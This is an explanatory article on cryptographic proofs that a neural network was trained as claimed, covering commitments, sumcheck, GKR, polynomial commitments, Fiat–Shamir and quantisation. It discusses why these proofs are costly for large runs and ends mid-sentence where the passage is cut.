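# Cryptographic proofs that a neural network was trained as claimed, and why they are too slow for large training runs

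## What a proof of training has to show

A proof of training is a cryptographic proof that a particular neural network was produced by running a stated training procedure on stated data. It is an application of verifiable computing, the branch of cryptography that studies how a party with little computing power can check a large computation done by someone else. The prover does the computation and has to show that it is correct, and the verifier checks it. In a proof of training, the prover is usually an AI developer, or a company that trains models on its own chips for customers, and the verifier is someone who must rely on the finished model without having seen the training.

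The verifier could repeat the training and compare results, but that takes as much computation as the original training did. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government auditing this way would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined. The developer would also have to hand over its data and its model, which many developers keep secret.

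Verifiers want to know different things. A customer may pay a service to fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on the customer's own data. The service could skip part of the data or use different settings than it promised, and the customer sees only the result (Xia, Xu and Wang 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*). Auditing data use is harder. California's AB 2013 and the EU's AI Act require developers to publish summaries of their training data, but Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026, *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*) find it very difficult to verify that a developer has reported everything, because an auditor has to know which texts to test for. A regulator may care only about how much computation the training used. The AI Act sets a threshold of about 10^25 arithmetic operations for models with systemic risk, and a US executive order used 10^26 until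 it was revoked in 2025. Both relied on developers' own reports (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang 2026, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*).

A good test for any scheme is whether it can verify a developer's claim that a banned dataset, such as patient records gathered without consent, was not used to train its model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists verifying such a claim as an unsolved problem.

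### One training step

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, each using the same few operations. The trainer draws a batch of examples from the data. In the forward pass, the network computes its outputs for the batch. A loss function turns the errors in those outputs into a single number, the loss. The backward pass computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and an optimiser uses the gradient to update the weights.

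A very small network might have one weight, w = 2, and multiply its input by w. The batch holds one example, the input 3 with the right answer 5. The forward pass gives 6, so the squared-error loss is (6 − 5)² = 1. The gradient is 2 × (6 − 5) × 3 = 6, and an optimiser with a learning rate of 0.01 subtracts 0.06, so the new weight is 1.94. Training a large language model follows the same steps with billions of weights, and the loss measures how little probability the model gave to the word fragment that came next.

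The whole step fits in one line:

W(t+1) = U(W(t), B(t), r(t))

W(t) is the state after t steps, meaning the weights and any running averages that the optimiser keeps. B(t) is the batch, and r(t) is the seed from which the software generates any randomness the step needs. The training specification defines the update rule U by fixing the network's architecture, the loss, the optimiser, the learning rates and the precision of the arithmetic. A run starts from W(0), applies the rule T times and ends with W(T), the model. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) uses nearly the same notation and calls a recorded step invalid when the recorded next state differs from what the declared rule would give. Checking a run means establishing that it has no invalid steps.

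### Fingerprints for large data

The proof must be tied to specific data and weights without the verifier receiving them. The weights of the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 take up about 810 gigabytes, and a developer may not want to share its weights. The prover can instead publish a commitment, a short fingerprint of the data and weights that it can later "open" to reveal the contents. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025), a commitment must be hiding, so that the fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, and binding, so that the prover cannot open it to anything else.

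Commitments are usually built from a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files that give the same string, so a hash alone is binding. To make the commitment hiding as well, the prover hashes a secret random number along with the file. Otherwise, anyone who guessed the file's contents could confirm the guess by hashing it and comparing the results.

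A Merkle tree lets the trainer commit to a dataset and later prove that one batch belongs to it without revealing the other batches. If the trainer hashed the whole dataset at once, it would have to reveal all of it to prove anything about one batch. With eight batches, the trainer hashes each one, hashes the eight strings in pairs to get four, hashes those in pairs to get two, and hashes the last two into a single string, the root, which it publishes. To show later that batch 3 belongs to the committed data, the trainer supplies the batch and three strings: the hash of batch 4, the joint hash of batches 1 and 2, and the joint hash of batches 5 to 8. The verifier recomputes the root from these and checks that it matches the published one. Each doubling of the data adds only one string, so thirty are enough for a billion batches.

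Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that, before training starts, the trainer publish one hash computed from the hash of the specification, the Merkle root of the dataset and the Merkle root of the initial weights.

### The claim

The public part of the claim consists of the number of steps T and four commitments: to the specification, the dataset, the initial weights W(0) and the final weights W(T). The prover then claims to know a specification, a dataset, the seeds and a full sequence of states W(0), W(1), …, W(T) such that:

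1. the published commitments open to them;
2. each batch B(t) is the one that the specification selects from the committed dataset at step t;
3. W(t+1) = U(W(t), B(t), r(t)) for every t from 0 to T − 1.

The witness is everything the prover knows and keeps hidden, including the intermediate results. In the one-weight example, it would contain the weight, the data, the seed, the output 6, the loss 1 and the gradient 6.

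A useful proof of training has to establish that the prover knows the data, in the sense of holding it. A hash reduces a large file to a short string, so countless files share any given string, and the claim that some dataset matches the commitment is almost meaningless. Balan and colleagues make the same point with the standard hash function SHA-256. Nobody can produce two inputs with the same hash, although a simple counting argument proves that such pairs exist.

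The specification needs a separate rule for the initial weights, W(0), because, as Choi and colleagues remark, it is easy to fake a training record by declaring that training began at the finished model. The developer in the test case could secretly train on the patient records, commit to the result as its "initial" weights, run one honest step on clean data and give a valid proof of that step. To prevent this, the specification must require either that W(0) be generated from a seed the developer could not choose freely or that an earlier proof cover it.

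Cryptographers want such a proof to have four properties. Completeness means that a trainer who ran the committed specification on the committed data can produce a proof the verifier accepts. Soundness means that a trainer who skipped steps, swapped batches or substituted other weights can get a proof accepted only with negligible probability. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing about the data or the model except that the claim is true. Succinctness means that the proof is far shorter than a record of the training run, and that checking it is far quicker than repeating the run.

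Researchers have built systems with all four properties for small networks. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes a prover that, after every training step, publishes a commitment to the current weights and a proof covering all the steps so far. For a network of 10 million weights, the proof is 1.63 megabytes and takes 130 milliseconds to verify, regardless of the length of the run or the size of the dataset. The prover spends far longer on the proof than on the training.

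In practical systems, soundness usually holds only against a cheater with limited computing power. Specialists call such a proof an "argument", but most people, including Balan and colleagues, use "proof" for both kinds. Completeness is harder to guarantee on graphics chips (GPUs), because ordinary training on them does not give identical results twice. The order in which the chips add numbers varies, and each order rounds differently. Most existing provers avoid this by converting the model to whole-number arithmetic, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that the proof then covers a different computation from the one the chips performed.

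### Four kinds of evidence

A proof of the claim above is a proof of execution. It shows that the committed dataset yields the model, but a developer who denies using the patient records must also show that they are not in that dataset, which it can do with a separate proof. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit in which the developer first publishes commitments to its data and weights, with a proof that training on the data produced the weights, and then answers auditors' queries. One query could be whether any item in the data matches one of the records. Somebody has to define a match, though, and an exact comparison misses a record that the developer has reformatted or paraphrased.

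An outcome proof concerns only the finished model. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the trainer commits to the weights, the auditor then picks test sequences, and the trainer proves the committed model's loss on them. Because the commitment comes first, the trainer cannot tune the model to the test. The paper's full title includes the phrase "proof of training", but the proof leaves out the backward pass and the optimiser, and Liang and colleagues themselves contrast it with a proof that a declared algorithm produced the model from committed data. In the test case, the auditor could use the patient records as test sequences. A suspiciously low loss would be the usual sign that the model had memorised them. An ordinary loss would be weak evidence that the model had not trained on them, since a model can train on a text without retaining much that a test can detect.

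Statistical tests can give somewhat better evidence than a single loss figure. In *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations*, Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026) found that two models rank a dataset's words by probability more similarly when neither has trained on it than when one has. Their test correctly cleared models on every dataset they tried, with no false positives. The result is still a statistical judgement, and the test requires a comparison model that the auditor knows has not trained on the dataset.

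In a replay, the verifier re-runs some or all of the training. The developer hands over the data, the settings and a series of saved states, and the verifier retrains from one saved state to the next and checks how closely the result matches. Choi and colleagues assume that the developer trusts the verifier with all this material. Hidden patient records would show up as a stretch of training that the declared data cannot reproduce, provided the verifier picks that stretch and there are enough records to matter. Choi and colleagues concede that any check that takes much less computation than full re-running will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in only a few items. Liu and Sharma partly address this by logging a fingerprint of every update and replaying a random selection, which lets a verifier check whether a given sample was in the log. A cheater's chance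 of escaping detection then depends on how many updates it falsified and how many the verifier replays.

A signed hardware statement is a record of which code a chip ran, signed by the chip with a secret key it holds. This is fast, but as Xia and colleagues note, it requires trusting the chip's maker and the secure area of the chip. If the signed code also recorded a hash of every file it loaded, the developer could show that the patient records were not among them. The signature covers only the code run on that chip, so it would not rule out the developer having used the records on other chips it may own.

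### What a perfect proof leaves open

The same difficulty remains even with a flawless proof of execution. The developer can train one model on clean data and prove it, then train another on the patient records and sell that one. Customers are protected if each answer comes with a proof that the committed model produced it. That does not help a regulator whose rule forbids the training itself, because a proof about one run gives no information about another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats checking declared computing and searching for undeclared computing as separate tasks. The search involves accounting for the use of known data centres and looking for hidden ones. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) combines the two tasks. Inspectors would establish that no forbidden run took place partly by tracing every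 specialised chip through the supply chain and having owners prove which runs did take place. The proofs of training would be of little use without the chip count.

Different training records can also lead to nearly the same model. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) introduces "forging", in which someone replaces the examples in a training record with others that lead, within a small tolerance, to the same weights. A developer could in principle train on patient records and afterwards construct a clean dataset that accounts for the result. An exact proof allows no such tolerance, which should make forging much harder. Committing to the data and the seeds before training begins, in a way that lets an outsider confirm the date, removes most of the remaining opportunities to forge.

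The developer chooses the committed data, and a proof of execution is just as valid for poisoned data as for good data. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) excludes attacks by a provider who freely chooses or forges the dataset from its threat model, and describes its assumptions as consistent with earlier work on proofs of training. For instance, the developer might have another model rewrite the patient records, then commit to the rewritten text. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose an additional proof that a public classifier flags less than an agreed share of the data, but this proof can be no more reliable than the classifier.

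The specification raises the same problem. A trainer can faithfully follow instructions that plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave, or that leave out safety training. The verifier may be unable to read those instructions. In the design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the auditor sees only the specification's hash, so any statement about its contents, such as an upper limit on total computation, needs its own proof. Baker and colleagues caution that even with that proof, verification cannot show whether a limit on computation addresses the danger that prompted it.

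## Checking a computation without repeating it

It is not obvious that anyone can check a long computation, such as a training run, with less work than repeating it. If a company adds up a billion numbers and reports the total, the natural way to check it is to add them again. According to the MIT lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026), computer scientists do not believe that every long computation has a short traditional proof, which a reader checks line by line.

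Cryptographers let a verifier check a computation without repeating it by using random numbers that the prover cannot predict. This leaves a tiny probability that a false claim gets through. In many schemes the verifier also questions the prover over several rounds, with a fresh random choice in each. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced these interactive proofs in the mid-1980s.

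### Freivalds' test

Most of the arithmetic in training a neural network is matrix multiplication, and a cheap test for it has existed since 1977, when Rūsiņš Freivalds published one. Suppose a supplier multiplies two matrices, A and B, and returns a matrix C:

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

The verifier picks a random vector r and computes two things, A(Br) and Cr. If C really is the product AB, they are equal for every r. With r = (1, 2):

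- Br = (5 + 12, 7 + 16) = (17, 23)
- A(Br) = (17 + 46, 51 + 92) = (63, 143)
- Cr = (19 + 44, 43 + 100) = (63, 143)

If the supplier returns 51 instead of 50 in the bottom right corner, A(Br) is still (63, 143) but Cr becomes (63, 145), so the verifier rejects the answer. With r = (1, 0), the verifier would have missed the error, because the column containing the wrong entry is multiplied by zero and both sides come to (19, 43). The verifier must therefore choose r at random, and only after the supplier has committed to an answer. A supplier who knew r in advance could put errors where r would not reveal them.

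The chance of drawing a bad r is easy to bound in a version of the check from Thaler (2023), *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, where the verifier draws a single random number s and uses the vector (1, s, s², …). The vectors (1, 2) and (1, 0) above are the cases s = 2 and s = 0. The wrong entry in that example changes the second number of Cr by s, so only s = 0 hides it. For an n × n matrix, the error in each entry of Cr is a polynomial in s of degree at most n − 1, which is zero for at most n − 1 values of s unless it is zero everywhere. If the verifier draws s from p possible values, a wrong product therefore passes with probability at most (n − 1)/p.

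For this to work, the arithmetic has to take place in a finite field. The simplest finite field consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, for some prime p, with every result replaced by its remainder on division by p. For example, 5 + 4 = 2 in the field with 7 elements. Results are never rounded, which matters because the test requires exact equality. With the floating-point numbers that graphics chips normally use, rounding would usually make an honestly computed product fail the test.

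Multiplying two n × n matrices in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications. The test takes 3n², because it computes three matrix-vector products (Br, A(Br) and Cr) that take n² each. At n = 16,384, the width of the internal vectors in the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model, ordinary multiplication takes 4.4 trillion multiplications and the test takes 805 million, more than 5,000 times fewer. With p = 2^61 − 1, the chance that a wrong product passes is below one in 10^14.

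If the verifier draws the entries of r at random from 0 and 1, a wrong product passes at most half the time. Repeating the check k times independently cuts this bound to 1/2^k but takes k times as much computation, according to the notes for the University of Washington's *CSE525* course.

To run the test, the verifier has to hold A, B and C, so if the supplier multiplies many matrices in a row, the verifier needs every intermediate product too. In training, those products would include the activations and gradients of every step. Sending them would take an enormous amount of communication and reveal information the developer wants to hide.

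### Why one random point can expose one wrong number

Freivalds' test works because it turns a row of numbers into a polynomial and evaluates it at one random point. Most later protocols do the same, and a small example from Thaler's book shows why this is effective. The lists (2, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 0) differ in one place. As polynomials they are 2 + x + x² and 2 + x, and in the field with 11 elements these agree only at x = 0. A verifier who compares the lists at one random position notices the difference a third of the time, while a verifier who compares the polynomials at a random x notices it ten times out of eleven. In a field with 2^61 − 1 elements, the second verifier would almost never miss it.

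The same fact holds for polynomials in several variables. Two different polynomials of total degree d agree on at most a fraction d/p of the points whose coordinates lie in a field with p elements. Cryptographers call this the Schwartz–Zippel lemma.

### Sumcheck

Sumcheck, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed around 1990, lets a verifier check an enormous sum while doing very little adding. The terms must be the values of a polynomial at every setting of its variables to 0 or 1, so a polynomial with 30 variables gives a sum of about a billion terms. Sumcheck handles one variable per round, which takes 30 rounds in this case, and each round replaces that variable's two possible values, 0 and 1, with a single random number.

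MIT's notes use the polynomial f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ in the field with 7 elements. The sum is 0 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. An honest prover claiming this total would take the following steps.

1. The prover adds up the terms over x₂ and leaves x₁ open, which gives g₁(X) = X + (X + 1) = 2X + 1. It sends this polynomial. The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 1 + 3 = 4, which matches the claim.
2. The verifier draws a random number, say 5, and computes g₁(5) = 11 = 4 in this field. The claim about four terms has become a claim about two: f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 4.
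3. The prover sends g₂(X) = f(5, X) = 5 + X. The verifier checks that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = 5 + 6 = 11 = 4.
4. The verifier draws another random number, say 3, and computes g₂(3) = 8 = 1. It then works out f(5, 3) = 8 = 1 for itself. The two agree, and it accepts.

The verifier evaluated f only once. Now suppose that the prover claims a total of 5. It cannot send the true polynomial 2X + 1, because 1 + 3 is not 5, so it has to send a false one, such as 3X + 1, which gives 1 + 4 = 5. The two polynomials agree only at X = 0. When the verifier draws 5, the prover's claim becomes f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 16 = 2, although the true value is 4. The prover has to send another false polynomial, perhaps 6X + 5, which passes the check because 5 + 11 = 16 = 2. The verifier draws 3 and gets 23 = 2 from this polynomial, but f(5, 3) = 1, so it rejects the claim.

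The cheater succeeds only if the verifier draws a number at which the false polynomial agrees with the true one. The prover's claim is then true, and it can behave honestly for the rest of the protocol. In the example, this happens with probability 1/7 in the first round and, if that fails, 1/7 in the second, for a total of 13/49, or about 27%. MIT's notes prove a general bound: if f has m variables and degree at most d in each, a false sum passes with probability at most m·d/p. The bound for the example is 2/7, or about 29%. For 30 variables of degree 2 in the field with 2^61 − 1 elements, it is less than one in 10^16.

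The prover also does a moderate amount of work. It goes through all the terms in the first round, but each random number halves the number of terms left, so all the rounds together take about twice as much work as the first.

### Sumcheck for matrix products

Each entry of a matrix product is a sum: the entry in row i and column j of C is the sum, over k, of A(i, k) × B(k, j). To apply sumcheck, the prover and verifier have to turn the matrices into polynomials. They write the row and column numbers in binary and find the simplest polynomial that gives the right entry whenever its variables are 0 or 1. This polynomial is the multilinear extension of the matrix, where "multilinear" means that no variable appears with a power above one. The extensions of the matrices in the earlier example are:

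- A(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y
- B(x, y) = 5 + 2x + y
- C(x, y) = 19 + 24x + 3y + 4xy

Setting x = 1 and y = 0 in the first polynomial gives 3, the entry in the second row and first column of A. The polynomial also has values at points such as (3, 5), which match no entry of A, and each of those values depends on every entry.

Thaler (2013), in *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation*, showed that the rule for multiplying matrices continues to hold at these extra points, so that one sumcheck is enough to verify the whole product. The verifier picks a random row value and a random column value, say 3 and 5, and computes C(3, 5) = 19 + 72 + 15 + 60 = 166 from the claimed answer. The prover has to show that this equals A(3, 0) × B(0, 5) + A(3, 1) × B(1, 5). The sum has two terms, so there is one round:

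- The prover sends g(X) = A(3, X) × B(X, 5) = (7 + X)(10 + 2X).
- The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 70 + 96 = 166.
- The verifier draws 4 and computes g(4) = 11 × 18 = 198.
- The verifier evaluates A(3, 4) = 11 and B(4, 5) = 18 for itself, multiplies them and gets 198.

(The field is large enough that none of these numbers exceeds p.) If the supplier had again put 51 in the corner, the extension of C would have been 19 + 24x + 3y + 5xy, with value 181 at (3, 5), and the supplier would have had to prove a false claim about the sum.

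For n = 16,384, the sum has 16,384 terms and sumcheck takes 14 rounds, with the prover sending three field elements in each. Thaler timed the method on 2,048 × 2,048 matrices. The multiplication took 18 seconds, or 74 seconds when carried out in the field, and the proof added 0.13 seconds. The verifier needed 2.9 seconds, nearly all of it to read the matrices. Proving overhead gets no lower than this, and the setup favored the prover, who did not have to commit to or hide anything because the verifier saw A, B and C in full.

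Sumcheck's main advantage over Freivalds' test is that the prover doesn't have to send the intermediate matrices when one product feeds into another. Sumcheck ends with a claim about A and B at one random point each, so if B came from an earlier multiplication, the prover can run a second sumcheck to prove the claim about B. Thaler gives the example of computing the diameter of a network with a million nodes, which involves a chain of matrix products. The proof takes kilobytes of communication, whereas sending even one intermediate matrix would take terabytes.

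### Proving a circuit layer by layer

Matrix products are only part of a training step. In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum published a protocol, now called GKR after their initials, that applies sumcheck to any computation that can be written as a circuit of additions and multiplications, provided the circuit is not too deep. They wanted a weak computer to be able to hand a job to a powerful one and check the answer. Earlier theory had ignored the prover's costs. According to MIT's notes, the prover's work in a well-known general protocol by Adi Shamir grows exponentially with the memory the computation uses. The notes also say that theorists called the prover Merlin, after the wizard. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum wanted a prover that didn't need unlimited computing power, and they put "interactive proofs for muggles" in their title.

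The circuit has layers of gates, with the inputs at the bottom and the output at the top. Each gate adds or multiplies two values from the layer below. MIT's *GKR Protocol* (2026) begins with a simple check that does not work. The verifier asks for the two values that feed into the output gate and checks that they produce the claimed output. If the output is false, at least one of the two values must be false. The verifier picks one at random, asks for the two values that feed into it, and continues down to the inputs, which it knows. To catch a cheater, it has to pick a false value at every layer, so with 20 layers it might succeed only once in a million attempts.

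GKR avoids the guessing by checking a whole layer at once. It treats the values in layer i as a table and uses the table's multilinear extension, V_i. A relation between neighbouring layers follows from the wiring:

V_i(z) = Σ [ add_i(z, a, b) × (V_{i+1}(a) + V_{i+1}(b)) + mult_i(z, a, b) × V_{i+1}(a) × V_{i+1}(b) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of gates a and b in the layer below. The function add_i(z, a, b) is 1 if gate z adds the values of a and b, and 0 otherwise. The function mult_i does the same for multiplication. Both functions extend to polynomials in the same way as the matrices. The right-hand side is a sum over all 0/1 values of the bits of a and b, so the prover can prove its value by sumcheck.

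At the end of the sumcheck, the verifier needs the value of the expression in square brackets at one random point. It can evaluate the two wiring functions itself if the wiring follows a regular pattern, as in matrix multiplication. The prover supplies the two values of V_{i+1}, which become the new claims to prove. Without a further step, the number of claims would double at each layer, so the verifier multiplies the two claims by random numbers and adds them, and the prover has to prove only the combined claim. Yaluhin's *Understanding GKR* describes this as the more common method in current software. The original GKR paper merged the claims differently.

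MIT's notes use the example of a circuit with three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, whose output is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₂ × x₃), in the field with 17 elements. With inputs 1, 0 and 1, the output is 1. One sumcheck reduces the claim about the output to two claims about the middle layer, that its extension equals 9 at the point (7, 11) and 12 at (2, 13). The inputs are one layer further down, and the verifier can evaluate their extension alone because it is 1 − u₂, where u₂ is the second coordinate of the point.

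For a circuit with 20 layers of about a million gates each, the formula above gives 40 rounds of sumcheck per layer, in which the prover sends 120 field elements. Over all 20 layers, the prover sends about 2,400 elements, or some 40 kilobytes at 16 bytes each, for a computation of 21 million gates.

The first version of GKR was far too slow for the prover, because a direct implementation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of gates. Graham Cormode, Michael Mitzenmacher and Thaler reduced this to slightly more than proportional to the number of gates, and Thaler's 2013 paper removed the remaining excess for circuits with regular wiring. Thaler's prover ran at least 200 times faster than the earlier one and took less than ten times as long as an ordinary program evaluating the same circuit gate by gate. Good matrix multiplication software is faster than gate-by-gate evaluation,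 so the prover's true slowdown was greater.

### Hiding the inputs

In GKR the verifier finishes by evaluating the extension of the inputs, so it needs the inputs. In a proof of training, these are the weights and data the developer wants to keep secret.

A polynomial commitment solves this problem. It lets the prover prove the value of the table's extension at any point the verifier names, including points where the value depends on every entry, whereas a Merkle tree only lets the prover reveal single entries. The prover publishes the commitment, runs GKR, and then opens the commitment at the random point where GKR ends. It has to commit before learning the point because it could otherwise pick a table that gives the right value there.

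The KZG scheme, which Aniket Kate, Gregory Zaverucha and Ian Goldberg published in 2010, makes short openings possible by using a fact from school algebra, that f(X) has the value v at X = z exactly when f(X) − v is divisible by X − z. For example, f(X) = 2 + X + X² has the value 14 at X = 3, and f(X) − 14 = X² + X − 12 = (X − 3)(X + 4), so the prover can present the quotient X + 4 as evidence. If the prover claimed 15 instead, no polynomial quotient would exist. In KZG the prover sends a disguised value of the quotient at one secret point, and the verifier can check the multiplication without removing the disguise.

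Polynomial commitments also remove GKR's restriction to shallow circuits, as Kalai (2025) explains in *Lecture 22*. The prover lists the value on every wire of the original circuit and commits to this list, which is the witness described in the previous section. A second circuit takes the list as input and checks every gate separately, so it can be very shallow however deep the original is. The prover then runs GKR on the second circuit. Committing to the list takes a lot of computation. Yaluhin notes that commitments are often the slowest part of modern proof systems, and that GKR is attractive because the prover does not have to commit to intermediate values if the circuit is shallow enough to run GKR on it directly.

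Commitments alone do not make the conversation zero-knowledge, because the polynomials that the prover sends during sumcheck are sums of secret values. Yaluhin describes a way to mask them. The prover first commits to a random polynomial and states its sum. The verifier then picks a random multiplier, and the two run sumcheck on the original polynomial plus that multiple of the random one. The verifier can still check the total, but each message it receives looks random. Many systems leave this step out. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* warns that people in the cryptocurrency industry often say "ZK" when they mean only that a proof is succinct, so a developer who wants to protect its weights needs to know whether its proof system is also zero-knowledge.

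### Turning a conversation into a file

An interactive proof convinces only the verifier who took part. A regulator in another country who reads the transcript cannot tell whether the verifier chose the questions at random or agreed on them with the prover beforehand, so the prover would have to repeat the proof for every new verifier.

Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir showed in 1986 how to remove the interaction. The verifier's messages in sumcheck and GKR are just random numbers, so a good hash function can supply them. The prover hashes the claim and all the messages so far, including its latest polynomial, and uses the result as the next random number. If it changes the polynomial, the hash changes, and so does the random number it has to answer. The prover can therefore produce the proof alone and save it as a file. Anyone can then recompute the hashes and repeat the verifier's checks.

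The change weakens the guarantee because a cheater who produces a file can privately try different false messages until the hash gives a favourable number, while a cheater in a live conversation gets only one chance. The probability of error must therefore be far smaller. Yaluhin uses the example of a popular field with 2^31 − 1 elements, which suits ordinary processors. In that field, a false claim about the 20-layer circuit above would pass with a probability of up to about one in a million, and a computer could make a million attempts. Designers therefore do the basic arithmetic in the small field and draw the random numbers from an extension of it with about 2^124 elements, which lowers the probability below one in 10^34.

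The security of Fiat–Shamir also depends on the hash function behaving like a source of random numbers that cannot be predicted from within the computation. Research in 2025 showed that Fiat–Shamir can fail for some GKR-type proofs when an attacker designs a circuit that computes the hash itself. Designers can prevent this by choosing a hash function too complex for the circuit to compute.

### From Kilian to today's SNARKs

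In 1992, long before GKR, Joe Kilian found a different way to make proofs short. He started from probabilistically checkable proofs, which are long and highly redundant versions of ordinary proofs. If the statement is false, errors appear throughout such a proof, so a verifier who reads a few random symbols will probably find one. Kilian's prover hashes the long proof into a Merkle tree and sends the root. The verifier then picks random positions, and the prover reveals the symbols there along with the hashes that link them to the root. Silvio Micali later made the scheme non-interactive by applying the Fiat–Shamir method.

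By the early 1990s, a short file could in principle prove that a very long computation had been done correctly. But Thaler estimates in his book that a direct implementation of the early theory would have taken the prover trillions of years, even for very short computations.

Cloud computing revived interest in the problem. Thaler's 2013 paper describes a business that sends billions of transactions to a cloud provider and worries about dropped records, software bugs and hardware faults as well as fraud. Rosario Gennaro, Craig Gentry and Bryan Parno proposed a scheme for such customers in 2010. It relied on fully homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it, which Thaler judged too slow for practical use. In 2013 they and Mariana Raykova showed how to turn a circuit into a single question about whether one polynomial divides another, without probabilistically checkable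 proofs. Parno, Gentry, Raykova and Jon Howell built Pinocchio on this idea that year. Anyone could check its proofs without talking to the prover, and Thaler called it near-practical.

Such a proof is now called a SNARK, a succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge. "Argument of knowledge" covers two requirements from the previous section, that the proof is sound against any cheater with limited computing power and that the prover holds the witness. Blockchains have become the largest users of SNARKs. They often need to prove fairly simple statements, and today's provers are fast enough for that.

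### What the proofs assume

A plain interactive sumcheck or GKR proof needs no cryptographic assumption, so even a prover with unlimited computing power could cheat only by luck. The commitment and Fiat–Shamir add assumptions. Xia and colleagues point out that designers can pair the same interactive protocol with different commitment schemes. The choice of commitment therefore largely determines what a verifier has to trust.

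| Type of commitment | What must be true for it to be secure | Trusted setup | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curves with pairings, such as KZG | Certain problems on the curve are hard | Yes | Anyone who keeps the setup secret can forge proofs |
| Elliptic curves without a setup, such as Bulletproofs | Discrete logarithms on the curve are hard | No | Slower to check |
| Hash functions, such as FRI | Nobody can find two inputs with the same hash | No | Larger proofs |
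| Lattices | Certain problems on high-dimensional grids are hard | Usually no | Less mature |

In a trusted setup, someone generates a secret number, publishes values derived from it and then destroys the secret. In KZG the secret is the hidden point at which the verifier checks the division, and anyone who knows it can make a false division look correct. Several parties can generate the secret together, so that it stays safe as long as at least one of them destroys their share. This is workable for an agreement between rival governments, since each could take part and trust itself to destroy its share.

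A large quantum computer would break the two schemes based on elliptic curves, but the schemes based on hashes and lattices would probably survive. With a hash-based scheme, the verifier also has to assume very little, since Fiat–Shamir already requires a secure hash function.

### The prover carries the burden

The prover does much more work than the verifier. Xia and colleagues report that anyone can check a proof about an AI model in milliseconds to seconds. In VFT, a fine-tuning system they review, the prover needs 17 to 31 seconds on two to four data-centre GPUs to prove a single training step, and the verifier needs less than 0.2 seconds to check it. The proof of a whole run need not take much longer to check, because a prover can also prove that it has checked earlier proofs.

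In all of these methods, the prover still has to train the model. It also has to express every operation as exact arithmetic in a finite field and commit to the weights, the data and often a great many intermediate values. These steps take most of the computation. The sumcheck itself can be very fast, as in Thaler's 0.13 seconds for a matrix product.

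## Turning a training step into equations

Sumcheck and GKR work on whole numbers in a finite field and never round. GPUs train neural networks on floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a limited number of significant digits. In a matrix product, a GPU reads 16-bit inputs and keeps a 32-bit running sum for each entry of the result. By default it rounds the entry back to 16 bits, as *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) describes. Before proving a training step, the developer has to translate these operations into constraints, which are equations over the finite field that the witness must satisfy. The number of constraints is the usual measure of how much work the proof takes.

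### Fixed-point numbers

The standard translation for neural networks is quantisation (*ZKTorch*, 2025), which replaces each number with a whole number and a scale factor. Suppose the scale is 16 and the prover has to multiply a weight of 1.94 by an input of 2.7. The weight becomes 31, because 1.94 × 16 = 31.04, and the input becomes 43, because 2.7 × 16 = 43.2. Their product is 1,333, which includes the scale twice. To get back to a scale of 16, the prover divides by 16 and drops the remainder. The result is 83, which stands for 83/16 = 5.1875, while the true product is 5.238.

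A finite field has no operation for dividing and dropping the remainder, so the prover puts the quotient q and the remainder r into the witness and proves three things:

- 31 × 43 = 16 × q + r
- r lies between 0 and 15
- q lies between 0 and 511

The honest values are q = 83 and r = 5. Without the two limits, called range checks, a cheater could instead use q = 8,214 and r = 0 to claim that 1.94 × 2.7 is about 513. Those values also satisfy the equation in the field with 10,007 elements, because 16 × 8,214 = 131,424, which leaves a remainder of 1,333 on division by 10,007. The range checks keep the right-hand side at or below 8,191, so it cannot reach 10,007 and wrap around to zero.

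This problem grows with the size of the model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a prover for language models' answers that uses a prime of only about 2.1 billion, for speed. A sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach 537 million. Solberg therefore proves a bound for every equation, so that each one holds for ordinary whole numbers, not just in the field.

Matrix products need few range checks. Addition in the field is exact, so the prover can sum the products that make up an entry and rescale only the total. In the 16,384 × 16,384 example from the previous section, a single sumcheck covers the 4.4 trillion multiplications, and only 268 million rescalings remain.

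### Functions that are not sums of products

Between its matrix products, a network applies non-linear functions. The simplest is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. Some early systems avoided it by squaring the numbers instead, which changes the network. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, a proof system for training that the next section covers, prove ReLU exactly by writing each number in binary. In 8 bits, 83 is 01010011 and −83 is 10101101, where the first bit counts as −128 and therefore shows the sign. The prover commits to the bits and proves that:

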